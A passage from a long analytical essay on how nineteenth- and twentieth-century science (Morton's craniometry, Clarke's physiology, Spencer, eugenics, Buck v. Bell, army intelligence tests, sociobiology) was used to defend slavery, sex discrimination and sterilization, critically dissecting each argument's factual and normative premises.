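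Morton rarely wrote about politics, but he ended an 1844 book on Egyptian skulls by remarking that Black people in ancient Egypt had been servants and slaves, as they were in his own day. That claim is descriptive, but a reader who thought long-standing arrangements should continue could take it as a defence of slavery. Others were more direct. After Morton died in 1851, a Charleston medical journal praised him for having "given to the negro his true position as an inferior race". In 1854 the Southern surgeon Josiah Nott and the Egyptologist George Gliddon, who had sent Morton many of his Egyptian skulls, published *Types of Mankind*. The book, which sold out at once, argued that Black people were a separate and permanently inferior species.

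An argument from the skulls to slavery would have to run roughly as follows:

1. Black people have smaller skulls, on average, than white people.
2. People with smaller skulls are less intelligent.
3. More intelligent people may enslave less intelligent people.
4. Therefore white people may enslave Black people.

The first premise was true of the skulls Morton had. The second was weak even by the standards of the day. Big people tend to have big heads, and the craniologist Joseph Davis complained that Morton had not separated women's skulls from men's. The premises also fail to support the conclusion, because the first is only about averages. Tiedemann's ranges overlap so much that the argument would also allow many Black people to enslave white people. Thomas Jefferson had rejected the third premise in a letter of 1809, although he owned slaves and suspected that Black people were less intelligent.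 He wrote that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him the owner of other people or their property.

### The dispute over Morton's measurements

In 1978 Stephen Jay Gould argued that Morton had unconsciously distorted his data, and he repeated the argument in his bestseller *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). Part of his evidence came from comparing two sets of Morton's measurements. Morton had first filled the skulls with seed, but the results were inconsistent, so he measured them again with lead shot. All the averages rose, but by Gould's calculation the African average rose by 5.4 cubic inches, the Native American by 2.2 and the Caucasian by 1.8. Seed is light and can be packed more or less tightly, while lead shot can't. Gould suggested that Morton had filled large African skulls loosely with seed and had used his thumb to push extra seed into small Caucasian ones.

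Lewis, DeGusta and colleagues (2011), in *The Mismeasure of Science*, remeasured 308 of the 670 skulls for which Morton had published a capacity. They found that he had seriously mismeasured only seven, and that the errors didn't favour white people. The skull he overestimated most belonged to an Egyptian whom he classed as Black. They also found several mistakes in Gould's work. Gould had written, for example, that Morton never reported averages for separate Native American peoples, and that this omission hid the large skulls of the Iroquois. Morton reported such averages at least twelve times in *Crania Americana* and remarked that the Iroquois came close to the Caucasian average.

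But the measurements that Lewis and colleagues checked were those Morton had made with shot. As Weisberg and Paul (2016) point out in *Morton, Gould, and Bias*, Gould had always accepted those. His argument depended on the difference between the shot and seed measurements, so showing that the shot measurements were accurate could not refute it. Weisberg and Paul are right about this, but it doesn't answer another point that Lewis and colleagues made. For Native American skulls, where Morton published both figures, individual changes ranged from a loss of 10 cubic inches to a gain of 12, which looks more like carelessness than prejudice.

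Mitchell found some of the missing seed measurements, which Morton had written in his own copy of an 1840 catalogue. For skulls measured both ways, the average rise was 1.9 cubic inches for Africans and 3.4 for Caucasians, the reverse of the pattern Gould had inferred. According to Mitchell, Gould probably went wrong by comparing averages for partly different sets of skulls, because Morton had borrowed many skulls in 1839 and later returned them. The new African figure comes from only five of the 29 skulls in the 1839 sample, which is too few to prove that Morton was unbiased, but the finding removes the main evidence that his measurements were biased.

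Gould's critics were largely right that Morton's opinions had not biased his skull measurements, and they took this as a victory for scientific method. But accurate measurements did not strengthen the defence of slavery, because its faults lay in the steps from the measurements to the conclusion. Gould's readers may have wrongly learned that to answer a racist use of data, we must find something wrong with the data.

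### Douglass at Western Reserve College

Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and become the best-known Black abolitionist in America, answered Morton, Nott and Gliddon in a speech at Western Reserve College in Ohio in July 1854. The college's president and faculty had tried to get the students to withdraw their invitation, but nearly three thousand people came to hear him.

Douglass, in *The Claims of the Negro Ethnologically Considered*, began with an argument from a Richmond newspaper. The newspaper conceded that if Black people had the same right to liberty as white people, slavery was "the greatest wrong and robbery", but it denied that they had this right because a Black person was not a man. This argument at least stated its norm openly. Douglass agreed that all men have a right to liberty, so the dispute was over whether Black people were men, which is a question of fact.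 He thought simple observations could settle it, since people see at once that a monkey is not a man, and a horse accepts a Black man as its master.

Morton had gone to great lengths to separate the ancient Egyptians from Black Africans, yet described them as brown, with rather thick lips and black, curly hair. Douglass observed that an American who looked like that would easily be recognized as a Negro. He complained that illustrators drew the finest European heads beside the worst African ones. In Ireland, he said, he had addressed thousands of poor people who had the same posture and vacant expression as plantation slaves, while educated Irish people were as handsome as any in the world. He thought that "the very crimes of slavery become slavery's best defence", because slavery produced ignorance that its defenders then used to justify it.

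Some of Douglass's own science was poor. He believed, for example, that children inherit their intellect from their mothers. He also came close to the moralistic fallacy, inferring that something is false because it would be bad if true. When he asked whether all races had a common ancestry, he counted "the welfare of the world" among the things that should decide the answer.

None of this weakens his conclusion, because at the end of the speech he granted, for the sake of argument, that his opponents were right about the Egyptians and that the races had separate origins. "Does it follow," he asked, "that to enslave and imbrute him is either just or wise?" He thought not, because in his view human rights rest on wants that all people share, wherever their ancestors came from. This reply is safer than Tiedemann's, for the same reason that Harden advises egalitarians not to rely on genetic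 sameness.

### Women's nerves and the professions

In April 1873 the U.S. Supreme Court allowed Illinois to refuse a law licence to Myra Bradwell, who edited a legal newspaper in Chicago and had passed the bar examination. Most of the justices held only that the Constitution did not protect a right to practise law in a state. Justice Joseph Bradley, joined by two others, wrote that women's "natural and proper timidity and delicacy" made them unfit for many occupations, and that their destiny was to be wives and mothers. By calling the timidity "proper" as well as "natural", Bradley included a value judgment in his premise. He supported that judgment by appealing to "the law of the Creator".

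Bradley cited no evidence that women were timid. He admitted that many women never married, but held that the law must follow the general rule and ignore exceptions. That was a weak reason to reject an applicant who had just passed the examination. Male lawyers gained because they were spared the competition, but not for long. The Illinois legislature had already opened nearly all occupations to women the year before, without any new evidence about whether women were timid.

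John Stuart Mill had answered this kind of argument in *The Subjection of Women* (1869). He wrote that nobody could know women's nature from observing women whom men had trained to please them. He compared men to someone who keeps half of a tree in a hothouse and the other half in the snow, and then believes that it grows that way by itself. He added that forbidding women to do what they can't do is pointless, and that if they do a job worse than men, competition will keep them out. This second argument works even if Bradley was right about women's timidity, because a client who wants a bold lawyer can hire one.

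Later in 1873 the Boston physician Edward Clarke, who had taught at Harvard's medical school, published *Sex in Education*. He agreed that a woman had a right to do whatever she could do, but wrote that the question of what she could do had to be answered "from physiology, not from ethics or metaphysics". Clarke believed that the body has a limited supply of energy, so a girl who studied as hard as a boy during adolescence, without resting when she menstruated, would take energy from her developing reproductive organs and might become ill or sterile. He described a handful of patients, one of whom had fallen ill at Vassar, a women's college. He recommended fewer hours of study for girls and time off each month. This would have made it hard to teach them alongside boys, and the book gave colleges that didn't want to admit women a medical reason to refuse them.

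Clarke's bridge premise was that schools should not ruin girls' health, and few people would dispute it. He was wrong to think he could leave ethics out, since he needed that premise and also had to assume that protecting a girl's fertility mattered more than what she might learn. But the weakest part of his book was the physiology. Mill's point about competition does not answer it, because Clarke admitted that girls could do the work and claimed only that it harmed them. Testing that claim required evidence about the health of girls who studied.

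Mary Putnam Jacobi, a physician in New York, sent out a thousand questionnaires about menstruation, pain, schooling and exercise, and received 268 replies. About 35 per cent of the women reported no pain or weakness. She also measured women's pulse and muscular strength over the monthly cycle. She concluded that healthy, well-nourished women had no need to rest during menstruation. Her study, submitted anonymously, won a Harvard medical prize in 1876. Because only about a quarter of the women replied, they may not have been typical. Her evidence was still far better than Clarke's, which came from patients he had met because they were ill.

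### Poor relief and the survival of the fittest

Herbert Spencer opposed state relief for the poor in *Social Statics* (1851). He claimed as fact that hardship teaches people to provide for themselves, and that relief lets those who cannot do so survive and multiply at the expense of others. He admitted that it seemed hard for a clumsy workman to go hungry, or for widows and orphans to have to struggle for their lives. But he wrote that if one considered humanity as a whole, "these harsh fatalities are seen to be full of the highest beneficence". The bridge premise is that the state may let some people suffer for the benefit of later generations. His second premise was that the state has no right to tax one person to support another, though he approved of private charity.

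Spencer's own examples show a factual gap in the first argument. If a bricklayer dies in a fall and his widow goes hungry, her hunger doesn't indicate any defect in her or her children, so the race gains nothing when they starve. The argument from taxation avoids this problem, but it doesn't depend on biology.

In *What Social Classes Owe to Each Other* (1883), the American sociologist William Graham Sumner, who taught at Yale, described how two reformers, A and B, decide what C must do for D, who is poor. C is the "Forgotten Man", who works, pays for the scheme and has no say in it. Sumner was right that somebody has to pay for relief. His argument also needed a norm, that nobody owes a stranger more than respect and fair dealing, and he argued for it openly. But he could be careless, as when he wrote that "a drunkard in the gutter is just where he ought to be", according to "the fitness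 and tendency of things". This "ought" could be predictive, as in "the parcel ought to arrive by Friday", which would make the sentence a plausible forecast about drunkards, but it sounds like a moral judgement about whether anyone should help him.

Taxpayers and employers stood to gain from such views, although Sumner also attacked the tariffs that protected American manufacturers. Lester Ward, a botanist and sociologist who worked for the federal government, answered him in the 1880s and 1890s. Ward argued that civilization consists largely of interfering with nature, and that crops do best when a farmer removes the plants that compete with them. His argument refutes the claim that unrestricted competition is best because it is natural, but it doesn't address the objection that C still has to pay.

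### Who were the social Darwinists?

The historian Richard Hofstadter popularized the label "social Darwinist" for Spencer and Sumner. His *Social Darwinism in American Thought* (1944) described how conservatives after the Civil War used "the struggle for existence" and "the survival of the fittest" to defend unregulated business and oppose reform. Hofstadter did not think Darwin's theory required these positions. He observed that the Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin, who emphasized mutual aid among animals, had read Darwin as logically as Sumner had.

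Robert Bannister objected in *Social Darwinism: Science and Myth* (1979) that hardly any such conservatives existed. In his account, reformers made up the figure of the social Darwinist to insult defenders of the free market, most of whom relied on older ideas about liberty, thrift and economic law. Thomas Leonard, a historian of economics, developed the case in 2009, noting that the term was rare before Hofstadter's book and that the people who used it were nearly always attacking somebody. He added that many progressive opponents of the free market wanted the state to control who had children, so it is misleading to treat biological politics as particularly conservative.

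The critics are right that "social Darwinism" is a misleading label. Spencer published his attack on poor relief eight years before *On the Origin of Species*. He also believed that people pass on habits they have acquired through effort, which Darwin's theory does not require. In 1959, Irvin Wyllie looked for businessmen who had used Darwin to justify their wealth and found very few, since most credited hard work and God.

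But this doesn't clear Spencer or Sumner of the bad inference. Whatever label we give him, Spencer argued that letting the weak fail was beneficial because of what nature achieves by it. For a time, Sumner wrote that the only alternative to the survival of the fittest was the survival of the unfittest, which makes a biological process sound like a policy. Bannister and Leonard show that such passages were less common and less influential than Hofstadter's readers supposed.

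### Whether the science came first

In all three cases the hierarchy was older than the science. Virginia had written slavery into law by the 1660s, long before Morton began collecting skulls in 1830. Courts had kept women out of the legal profession for centuries before Clarke wrote about their energy, and Bradley's opinion appeared months before Clarke's book. The English clergyman Joseph Townsend was already arguing against poor relief in 1786, using a story about goats and dogs on a Pacific island, where hunger limited the numbers of both.

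The same theory of race could also accompany either support for slavery or opposition to it. The Charleston minister and naturalist John Bachman insisted, against Morton, that all races belonged to one species, yet he defended slavery. Louis Agassiz, a Harvard zoologist who thought the races had separate origins, said he opposed it. This mismatch suggests that the theories did not produce the politics.

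The historian Barbara Fields suggested in 1990 why people wanted scientific reasons for arrangements that already existed. A society that takes inequality for granted needs no special theory of why some people are unfree. But Americans had declared that all men are created equal, so those who kept slaves had to explain why the principle did not apply to them. The Richmond newspaper did this when it accepted the right to liberty but denied that Black people were men. AAIHS's *Slavery and Disability Discourse* similarly traces drapetomania to a century of debate over abolition.

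Some people believed the science, though, and did not merely use it as an excuse. UNC Press' *The proliferation of racism through medical education* describes research by the historian Christopher Willoughby, who found that racist ideas were a basic part of what American medical schools taught, in the North as well as the South. Students learned these ideas there rather than inventing them to defend slavery, and they treated patients accordingly. Reasons offered afterwards to justify a practice can also do harm themselves. M. Carey Thomas, later president of Bryn Mawr College, recalled that when she was young nobody knew whether women's health could stand a college education, and that Clarke's book had haunted her and her friends.

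## Eugenics, sterilization and immigration restriction

Eugenics is the programme of improving a population by controlling who has children. Eugenicists wanted new laws, whereas most of the writers who used biology to defend slavery or oppose poor relief wanted the law to stay as it was. In the United States, eugenics led to the compulsory sterilization of tens of thousands of people.

### Galton's eminent families

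Francis Galton, a half-cousin of Charles Darwin, published *Hereditary Genius* in 1869. He looked up the relatives of judges, statesmen, scientists and other distinguished men. By his standard about one man in four thousand was eminent, but the rate was far higher among the sons and brothers of eminent men. He concluded that people inherit ability, and that arranged marriages over several generations could produce a highly gifted race, much as breeders produce fast horses.

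A judge's son also inherits money and useful friends, so the pattern does not show how much of it is due to heredity. Galton replied that the adopted relatives of popes had similar help and rarely distinguished themselves, though he admitted he had not studied them with special care.

The claim that people could breed a gifted race is descriptive, so even if true it does not show that they should. Galton added a norm, calling it "a duty we owe to humanity" to find out how far each generation can shape the gifts of the next, and to use that power for the benefit of future generations. He coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, from the Greek for "well-born". *Eugenics and Economics in the Progressive Era* (Leonard, 2005) quotes his later statement that its "first object" was to check the birth rate of the unfit, and its second to encourage the fit to marry early. A duty to future generations,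 which many people would accept, is not enough to justify checking the birth rate of the unfit. That also requires a premise about what the state may do to living people for the sake of those not yet born, which Galton's family trees could not provide.

### The case against Carrie Buck

Indiana passed the first American sterilization law in 1907. Courts struck down several of the early laws, so in 1922 Harry Laughlin of the Eugenics Record Office in New York published a model law designed to survive a challenge. Virginia used some of its language in a 1924 law that let the heads of state institutions sterilize inmates with hereditary "insanity" or "imbecility" if this would benefit both the inmate and society.

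*Three Generations, No Imbeciles* (Lombardo, 1985) traces how the law reached the U.S. Supreme Court. Albert Priddy, who ran the Virginia Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded, had been sterilizing women for years without clear authority. One of them sued him, and although he won, the judge warned him to stop until the law changed. After it changed, he wanted a test case before sterilizing anyone under it. He chose eighteen-year-old Carrie Buck, whose foster parents had her committed at seventeen, when she was unmarried and pregnant. Her mother, Emma, was already in the Colony.

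The state had to show that Carrie was feeble-minded and that her children probably would be too. At the trial in November 1924 it offered this evidence:

- Priddy testified that Carrie had a mental age of nine and her mother one of nearly eight.
- Neighbours and teachers described members of the family as peculiar. One witness remembered that Carrie had written notes to boys at school.
- A social worker said that Carrie's daughter Vivian, then seven months old, was "not quite normal".
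- Laughlin, who had never met Carrie, gave a written opinion that her defect was hereditary. He relied on a letter from Priddy, who had written that the family belonged to the "shiftless, ignorant, and worthless class of anti-social whites of the South".

Carrie's lawyer, Irving Whitehead, called no witnesses. The Virginia courts upheld the order to sterilize her, and in May 1927 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed by eight votes to one. Justice Pierce Butler dissented without giving reasons.

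### Holmes's premise about sacrifice

Holmes (1927), in *Buck v. Bell*, wrote the Court's opinion. He accepted the findings about Carrie and argued roughly as follows:

1. Carrie Buck has a hereditary mental defect, and any more children she had would probably share it and be a burden on the state.
2. The state may call on its best citizens to give their lives for the public welfare.
3. If it may do that, it may demand smaller sacrifices from people who "already sap the strength of the State".
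4. Therefore the state may sterilize Carrie Buck.

Holmes, who had been wounded three times in the Civil War, stated his norm openly, but his comparison with soldiers doesn't support it. A state usually conscripts people in an emergency, and it chooses them because they can fight, not because it would prefer fewer people like them. Holmes went from what a state may ask of people it values to what it may do to people it doesn't, as if contributing less entitled someone to less protection. Thomas Jefferson had rejected a similar idea when he wrote that Newton's superior understanding gave him no rights over other people.

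Holmes added that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes". But vaccination normally protects the person who receives it, and an infected person can endanger neighbours within days. The penalty for refusing vaccination in the case he cited was a five-dollar fine. Whitehead objected that sterilization was "permanent bodily mutilation", but only after he had lost, in a request for a rehearing that the Court refused.

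Holmes plainly thought sterilization was right as well as lawful. He wrote that it is "better for all the world" if society stops the "manifestly unfit from continuing their kind", and he told a friend that the decision had brought him near to the first principle of real reform. These statements count against a narrower reading of the opinion, in which he meant only that the Constitution allowed the law, much as Chief Justice Roberts later separated what the law is from what it should be. That reading has some support, because Holmes generally thought that judges should let legislatures make their own mistakes.

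The opinion's best-known sentence is "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." It was wrong even on the state's evidence, because testers at the time classed a person with a mental age of nine as a "moron", a grade above an imbecile.

### What the trial left out

Lombardo found school records showing that Carrie had reached the sixth grade in five years. The year before she left school, her teacher wrote "very good" for conduct and lessons. Vivian, the third generation, made the honour roll at her school before she died of an infection at age eight. Carrie told Lombardo in 1982 that she had become pregnant when her foster mother's nephew raped her. Her account, given nearly sixty years later, fits how quickly her foster parents had sent her away.

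Whitehead could have found much of this in 1924, but he was an old friend of the state's lawyer and had served on the Colony's board, where he approved Priddy's requests to sterilize patients. During the litigation, he and the state's lawyer reported together to the board that the case was "in admirable shape" for the Supreme Court. Lombardo concludes that Whitehead meant to lose, and the minutes of that meeting are hard to explain any other way.

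The Colony sterilized Carrie in October 1927. She later married twice, sang in a church choir and read a great deal. When a radio reporter asked in 1980 whether the operation had made her sad, she said it had, because "I wanted to have children", according to WFAE's *Emma, Carrie, Vivian*.

These discoveries refute the premise about Carrie's heredity, so the case against her fails, but they don't address Holmes's premise about sacrifice. Lombardo warned readers not to take his argument as approval of sterilizing people who did fit the law's description. A lawyer defending a woman with a real hereditary disability would have had to argue that the state had no right to sterilize her either.

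### How much sterilization could achieve

Eugenicists' own genetics also posed a problem for sterilization. Many of them thought that feeble-mindedness came from a single recessive gene, which causes a condition only in people who inherit it from both parents. Sterilizing those people would not stop healthy carriers, who have one copy, from passing the gene on.

If the harmful version makes up a share *q* of all copies of the gene, and people choose partners without regard to it, then a share *q*² of the population is affected and 2*q*(1 − *q*) are carriers. If nobody affected has children, the harmful version's share of all copies falls to *q* ÷ (1 + *nq*) after *n* generations. The table starts with one person in a hundred affected, so *q* is 0.1.

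| | Affected people per 10,000 | Carriers per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 1,800 |
| After one generation | 83 | 1,653 |
| After ten generations | 25 | 950 |

Ten generations is about 250 years. Resta and Paul (2023), in *The American Society of Human Genetics Struggles to Face Its Past*, point out that after about 1920 few eugenicists expected to eliminate such traits. They knew progress would be slow but still thought it worth making. A reduction of 17 per cent in one generation might seem worthwhile to someone who thought the operations did little harm. The calculation can't show whether it was worthwhile, and its assumption was false, since intellectual disability has many causes, including infections and injuries at birth.

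Tabery, Novak and colleagues (2023) report in *Victims of eugenic sterilisation in Utah* that over 60,000 people were sterilized nationally under laws in 32 states. California accounted for about 20,000 of them and Virginia for more than 8,300. In Utah, where at least 830 people were sterilized, the most common recorded age was between 15 and 19.

By the 1950s genetics clearly did not support the programme. In 1961 Utah's legislators removed the requirement for sterilization that a person be likely to pass on a defect, and let institutions sterilize people who were unlikely to be fit parents. The operations continued into the 1970s. The legislators replaced the factual premise when it failed but kept the conclusion, like the Charleston editor who gave up Cartwright's anatomy but still supported slavery.

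### Laughlin and Brigham on immigrants

Eugenicists also wanted to control who entered the country. In *Analysis of America's Modern Melting Pot*, Laughlin (1922) gave the immigration committee of the House of Representatives figures on what he called "social inadequacy", a condemnation presented as a classification. The category included crime, insanity and dependence on charity, among other things. He calculated each nationality's "quota" of prison and asylum inmates from its share of the American population, then compared the quota with the actual number. For crime, people born in Great Britain filled only 38 per cent of their quota, while the groups with high percentages came from southern and eastern Europe. The committee's chairman called the data "biologically and statistically thorough".

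Laughlin's comparison was not thorough, because it set immigrants, most of whom were adults, against a population that included children, who seldom go to prison. Suppose a country of 900 people has 300 children and 90 immigrants, all of them adults. The immigrants make up 10 per cent of the population but 15 per cent of the adults. If all adults were equally likely to go to prison and no children did, immigrants would make up 15 per cent of prisoners, which is 150 per cent of the quota based on their share of the population. Even accurate figures would not have shown that heredity, rather than poverty, caused any difference in imprisonment.

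In 1923 Carl Brigham, a psychologist at Princeton, published *A Study of American Intelligence*, based on the army's tests of recruits during the First World War. He ranked recruits from northern Europe above those from southern and eastern Europe, and put Black Americans lowest. Robert Yerkes, who had directed the testing, wrote in a foreword quoted by the Center for Genetics and Society that Brigham was presenting "not theories or opinions but facts". Brigham wrote that the steps needed to preserve American intelligence must be "dictated by science and not by political expediency", and that immigration should be "highly selective". Test scores alone cannot dictate a policy, so Brigham also needed the premises that a country ought to keep its average score up by turning people away and that it may judge an applicant by the average of his compatriots.

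Critics immediately disputed the factual claims. Brigham had found that immigrants who had lived in America for twenty years scored much higher than recent arrivals, and inferred that the quality of immigrants was declining. The anthropologist Franz Boas rejected this inference, according to JTA's *Digest of Public Opinion on Jewish Matters*. A simpler explanation is that after twenty years people know more English and more about American life. In a 1924 review reprinted in Facing History & Ourselves' *Challenging Racist Assumptions*, the Black educator Horace Mann Bond wrote that such tests had "degenerated into funds for propaganda". He also pointed out that Black recruits from some northern states had outscored white recruits from some southern ones.

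In 1930 Brigham agreed with much of this. He wrote that existing tests could not compare national or racial groups, partly because people who grew up speaking another language were at a disadvantage, and that his own study had been "without foundation". By then Congress had passed the Immigration Act of 1924, which capped yearly immigration from each European country at 2 per cent of the number of people born there who were living in the United States in 1890, before most southern and eastern Europeans arrived. Italy's quota fell from about 42,000 to under 4,000. The national quota system lasted until 1965.

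### Did the tests shape the Act?

In *Yerkes' Army Intelligence Tests*, a passage from *The Mismeasure of Man*, Gould (1981) claimed that congressional debates "frequently invoked the army data", and that the harsh quotas might never have become law without the data and eugenic propaganda. Two years later, Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein, the psychologist who had written "I.Q.", checked the record. According to their findings, quoted in Econlib (2011), the Immigration Act of 1924 doesn't mention intelligence tests, and the committees called none of the leading testers. Test results came up briefly in committee hearings and only once in more than 600 pages of floor debate, where other speakers criticized them and nobody defended them. Snyderman and Herrnstein also noted that the scores of different nationalities overlapped so much that they might have embarrassed the Act's supporters.

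Herrnstein had an interest in clearing the reputation of intelligence testing, but anyone can check the count of pages of debate, and Gould seems to have been wrong on this point. Steven Gelb and three colleagues replied in 1986, accusing Snyderman and Herrnstein of rewriting the history of mental testing. Snyderman and Herrnstein's case is also weakened because legislators may absorb an idea without citing it, and because a lobbyist for the Immigration Restriction League did recommend Brigham's book to a Senate committee in 1923. Even if the tests had little influence on the Act, it would not follow that eugenics had little, since Laughlin's prison and asylum figures reached the House committee with its chairman's approval. Calvin Coolidge, who signed the Act as president, had written in 1921 that "biological laws tell us that certain divergent people will not mix or blend" (quoted in Leonard,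 *Mistaking Eugenics for Social Darwinism*).

Still, the demand for restriction was older than the army tests. In the 1890s, Senator Henry Cabot Lodge was already making complaints like the one King quotes in *A Less Intelligent Class*, that the new immigrants came from "races most alien to the body of the American people". Congress first set national quotas in 1921, two years before Brigham's book. The Congressional Record (1924) lists petitions for the new bill from 930 residents of one New Jersey county and 1,468 citizens of three Kentucky counties. Congress would probably have restricted immigration even without the army tests. Eugenics may have mattered more to the form of the law, by giving a respectable reason to favour some Europeans over others.

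### Reformers who kept the ranking

Eugenicists asked the state to do things it had never done before, so they did not justify the status quo in the sense of arguing against changes to the law. The so-called social Darwinists, by contrast, wanted the state to leave people alone. Many eugenicists were progressives who also campaigned for shorter working hours and safer factories. *Illiberal Reformers* (Leonard, 2016) argues that the founders of the American regulatory state proposed using it to exclude people they thought inferior rather than help them. The economist Royal Meeker, for example, preferred a minimum wage to subsidies for low-paid workers because it would put the "unfit" out of work, after which the state could support them and prevent them from having children. Another economist, Henry Seager, wanted to "cut off lines of heredity" by isolation or sterilization.

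In *Progressive Racism*, a review of the book, Hovenkamp replies that conservatives of the time were just as racist. Because they wanted a small state, they mostly left discrimination to private employers and landlords, with the large exception of segregation in the South. He adds that from the 1920s progressives such as Boas led the attack on these ideas. Marshall Steinbaum and Bernard Weisberger went further and accused Leonard of using "cherry-picked quotes". Magness disputes this charge in *The Progressive Legacy Rolls On*. Leonard's quotations show that eugenics was respectable among reform economists, but they don't show that a minimum wage is a eugenic policy, since most people who support one today do so for different reasons.

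Eugenics is a clearer case of justifying the status quo if the status quo includes the existing social ranking. Galton measured ability by eminence, so he counted those already at the top as the fittest. Priddy treated poverty and unmarried motherhood as signs of a defect. Both took people's social rank as evidence of their biological worth, and the resulting policy was to reduce the number of people at the bottom rather than treat them better. Virginia's law applied only to inmates of state institutions, so a family that could afford to keep a disabled daughter at home could avoid it. Holmes dismissed an objection on this ground as the "usual last resort of constitutional arguments". Sterilization also benefited taxpayers. Virginia's governor had called for strict economy in the institutions, and sterilized inmates could leave the Colony and work, often as cheap domestic servants.

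The geneticist H. J. Muller supported eugenics, but in 1932 he attacked the "naïve doctrine" that the economically dominant classes and races are genetically superior. In the same paper, however, he wrote that the sterilization of "imbeciles" was "of course unquestionable". Muller thought that nobody could tell good heredity from good luck until society had abolished classes, and he moved to the Soviet Union, where he failed to interest Stalin in a plan to inseminate women with the sperm of outstanding men.

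### What Germany borrowed

In July 1933 the Nazi government passed a law for the compulsory sterilization of people with conditions it classed as hereditary. Lombardo says that both this law and Virginia's were based on Laughlin's model and share much of their language. German officials knew the American laws and cited them, and in 1936 the University of Heidelberg gave Laughlin an honorary degree. But Germany had had its own eugenics movement since the 1890s, and Prussian officials had drafted a law for voluntary sterilization in 1932. The Nazi law went further than Virginia's by covering people outside institutions and setting up special courts to order the operations. Historians usually put the number of people sterilized at about 400,000, though Lombardo writes that Hitler sterilized "millions".

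American eugenicists gave the Nazis a model and a precedent for compulsory sterilization. Laughlin's model law had no counterpart to the murder of disabled patients, which began in 1939, or to the genocide of the Jews. Some defendants at Nuremberg still cited *Buck v. Bell*. The ruling could not excuse murder, but because of it American prosecutors could only awkwardly treat compulsory sterilization as a peculiarly Nazi idea.

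### Apologies, and the argument in 2026

In 1989 and 2007, German human geneticists issued statements about their field's past. In January 2023, the American Society of Human Genetics apologized in *ASHG Documents and Apologizes for Past Harms of Human Genetics Research* for leaders who had promoted eugenics and for its own "reticence and silence" when others used genetics to support discrimination. Smithsonian magazine's *Genetics Society Issues Apology for Ties to Eugenics and Racism* reports that nine of the Society's early leaders had held leading positions in the American Eugenics Society, three of them while president of the genetics society.

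The accompanying report, the American Society of Human Genetics' *Facing Our History* (2023), says that eugenics lost popular support after the Second World War, once people realized how American policies had inspired Nazi atrocities. Resta and Paul welcome the apology but dispute this history, noting that state sterilization continued for decades and that Francis Crick, Linus Pauling and other prominent scientists kept arguing for control over human reproduction. They also object that the report presents Muller only as a critic of eugenics. In his 1949 presidential address to the Society, he proposed that the 3 per cent of people with the most harmful mutations should volunteer not to have children.

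Muller is also a problem for the report's claim that eugenicists "misused" genetics. He had won a Nobel Prize for showing that X-rays cause mutations, and his worry about accumulating mutations was a serious scientific hypothesis. Anyone who objects to his proposal has to explain why it is wrong to ask people not to have children for this reason, or why a voluntary scheme would not stay voluntary. Resta and Paul note that scholars still disagree about whether eugenics requires state control. If it doesn't, the word might cover parents who test embryos for disease, and calling what they do eugenic would not show that it is wrong.

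The argument has become more prominent in 2026. Nautilus' *The Return of a Discredited Pseudoscience* (2026) quotes the anthropologist Rebecca Sear as saying that eugenics is having "a fully-fledged revival". It also reports that in March, when asked about two Pennsylvania teenagers accused of throwing a bomb, President Trump complained that many such people "were let in here" and told his interviewer that "they're not exactly your genetics". He offered no evidence about anyone's genes, and two people's genes would not by themselves justify restricting immigration anyway.

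Nautilus blames eugenics on the "mistaken notion" that selective breeding can improve the human race. The notion is not mistaken if "improve" means only changing how common a heritable trait is, since breeders have done this with cattle for centuries and heredity works in people too. But if it means making people better, someone has to say which traits are better and who may decide, and eugenicists usually chose people like themselves as both the standard and the judges.

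## The sociobiology dispute of 1975 and 1976

Edward O. Wilson, a Harvard zoologist known for his work on ants, published *Sociobiology: The New Synthesis* in 1975, when sterilizations under the old eugenic laws were only just ending in the United States. Within months, some of his colleagues accused him of reviving the kind of theory that had led to those laws. Wilson answered that he had already warned against the inference they attributed to him. Both sides published their arguments at length, so we can check which accusations hold up.

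### The chapter on humans

Sociobiology is the study of how social behaviour evolved. Wilson's book has more than 700 pages, and Quillette (2025) counts only 28 that apply sociobiology to humans. In them Wilson proposed looking at people "as though we were zoologists from another planet". He thought people were "absurdly easy to indoctrinate", perhaps because groups of conformers had outlasted other groups. He suggested homosexuality might have persisted because homosexual people helped their relatives. Undark's *New Evidence Revives Old Questions About E.O. Wilson and Race* (2022) reports that he also asked whether social classes differ genetically and found little evidence that they do.

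In *Against "Sociobiology"*, a letter to The New York Review of Books in November 1975, Allen, Beckwith and colleagues placed Wilson in a line of biological determinists that included Herbert Spencer and Arthur Jensen. The sixteen signers, among them Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, argued that such theories keep returning after scientists have refuted them because they provide "a genetic justification of the status quo" and of the privileges of certain classes, races or sexes. They added that earlier theories of this kind had helped bring about sterilization laws and the Nazi gas chambers.

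They also attributed an argument to Wilson, which runs as follows:

1. Whatever exists is adaptive, meaning that natural selection favoured it.
2. Whatever is adaptive is good.
3. Therefore whatever exists is good.

The argument is valid, and its second line is a bridge premise that Huxley and Moore had already discredited. But the signers quoted no passage in which Wilson asserts that premise. The first line also conflicts with their own account of the book. They complained that Wilson called people's reactions to outsiders "crude and primitive" and blamed social unrest on outdated moral codes, views that are inconsistent with thinking that everything is adaptive.

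The signers explained the conflict by saying that Wilson called behaviour adaptive or maladaptive to suit his own preferences. This is a different accusation, much like Mill's complaint about people who choose which instincts to trust. To support it, they needed examples of Wilson approving of something because it was adaptive. Their evidence was mostly his remarks on the advantages of spite and tribal warfare, neither of which he recommended.

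Wilson came closer to the inference in two other places. He wrote that "the best and the most entrepreneurial" people in an occupation usually get a disproportionate share of the rewards. If "best" means best at the job, this is a descriptive claim, but a reader could easily take it to mean that they deserve what they get. At the end of the chapter, he looked forward to a "genetically accurate and hence completely fair code of ethics". Here he inferred fairness directly from a fact about genes, which breaches Hume's law, although the passage concerns a future code of ethics and not the present social order. His critics quoted the first passage in 1976 but objected only to its anthropology, and they never mentioned the second.

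### Wilson's warning

Wilson (1975) replied in December with *For Sociobiology*. He called the comparison with eugenics "ugly, irresponsible, and totally false" and quoted an article he had published in the *New York Times Magazine* a month before the letter. There he had called the naturalistic fallacy, in the popular sense rather than Moore's, a "dangerous trap" for sociobiologists and had written that a genetic bias "cannot be used to justify a continuing practice". A tendency to wage war might be in our genes because it helped our ancestors, he wrote, but it could now lead to "global suicide".

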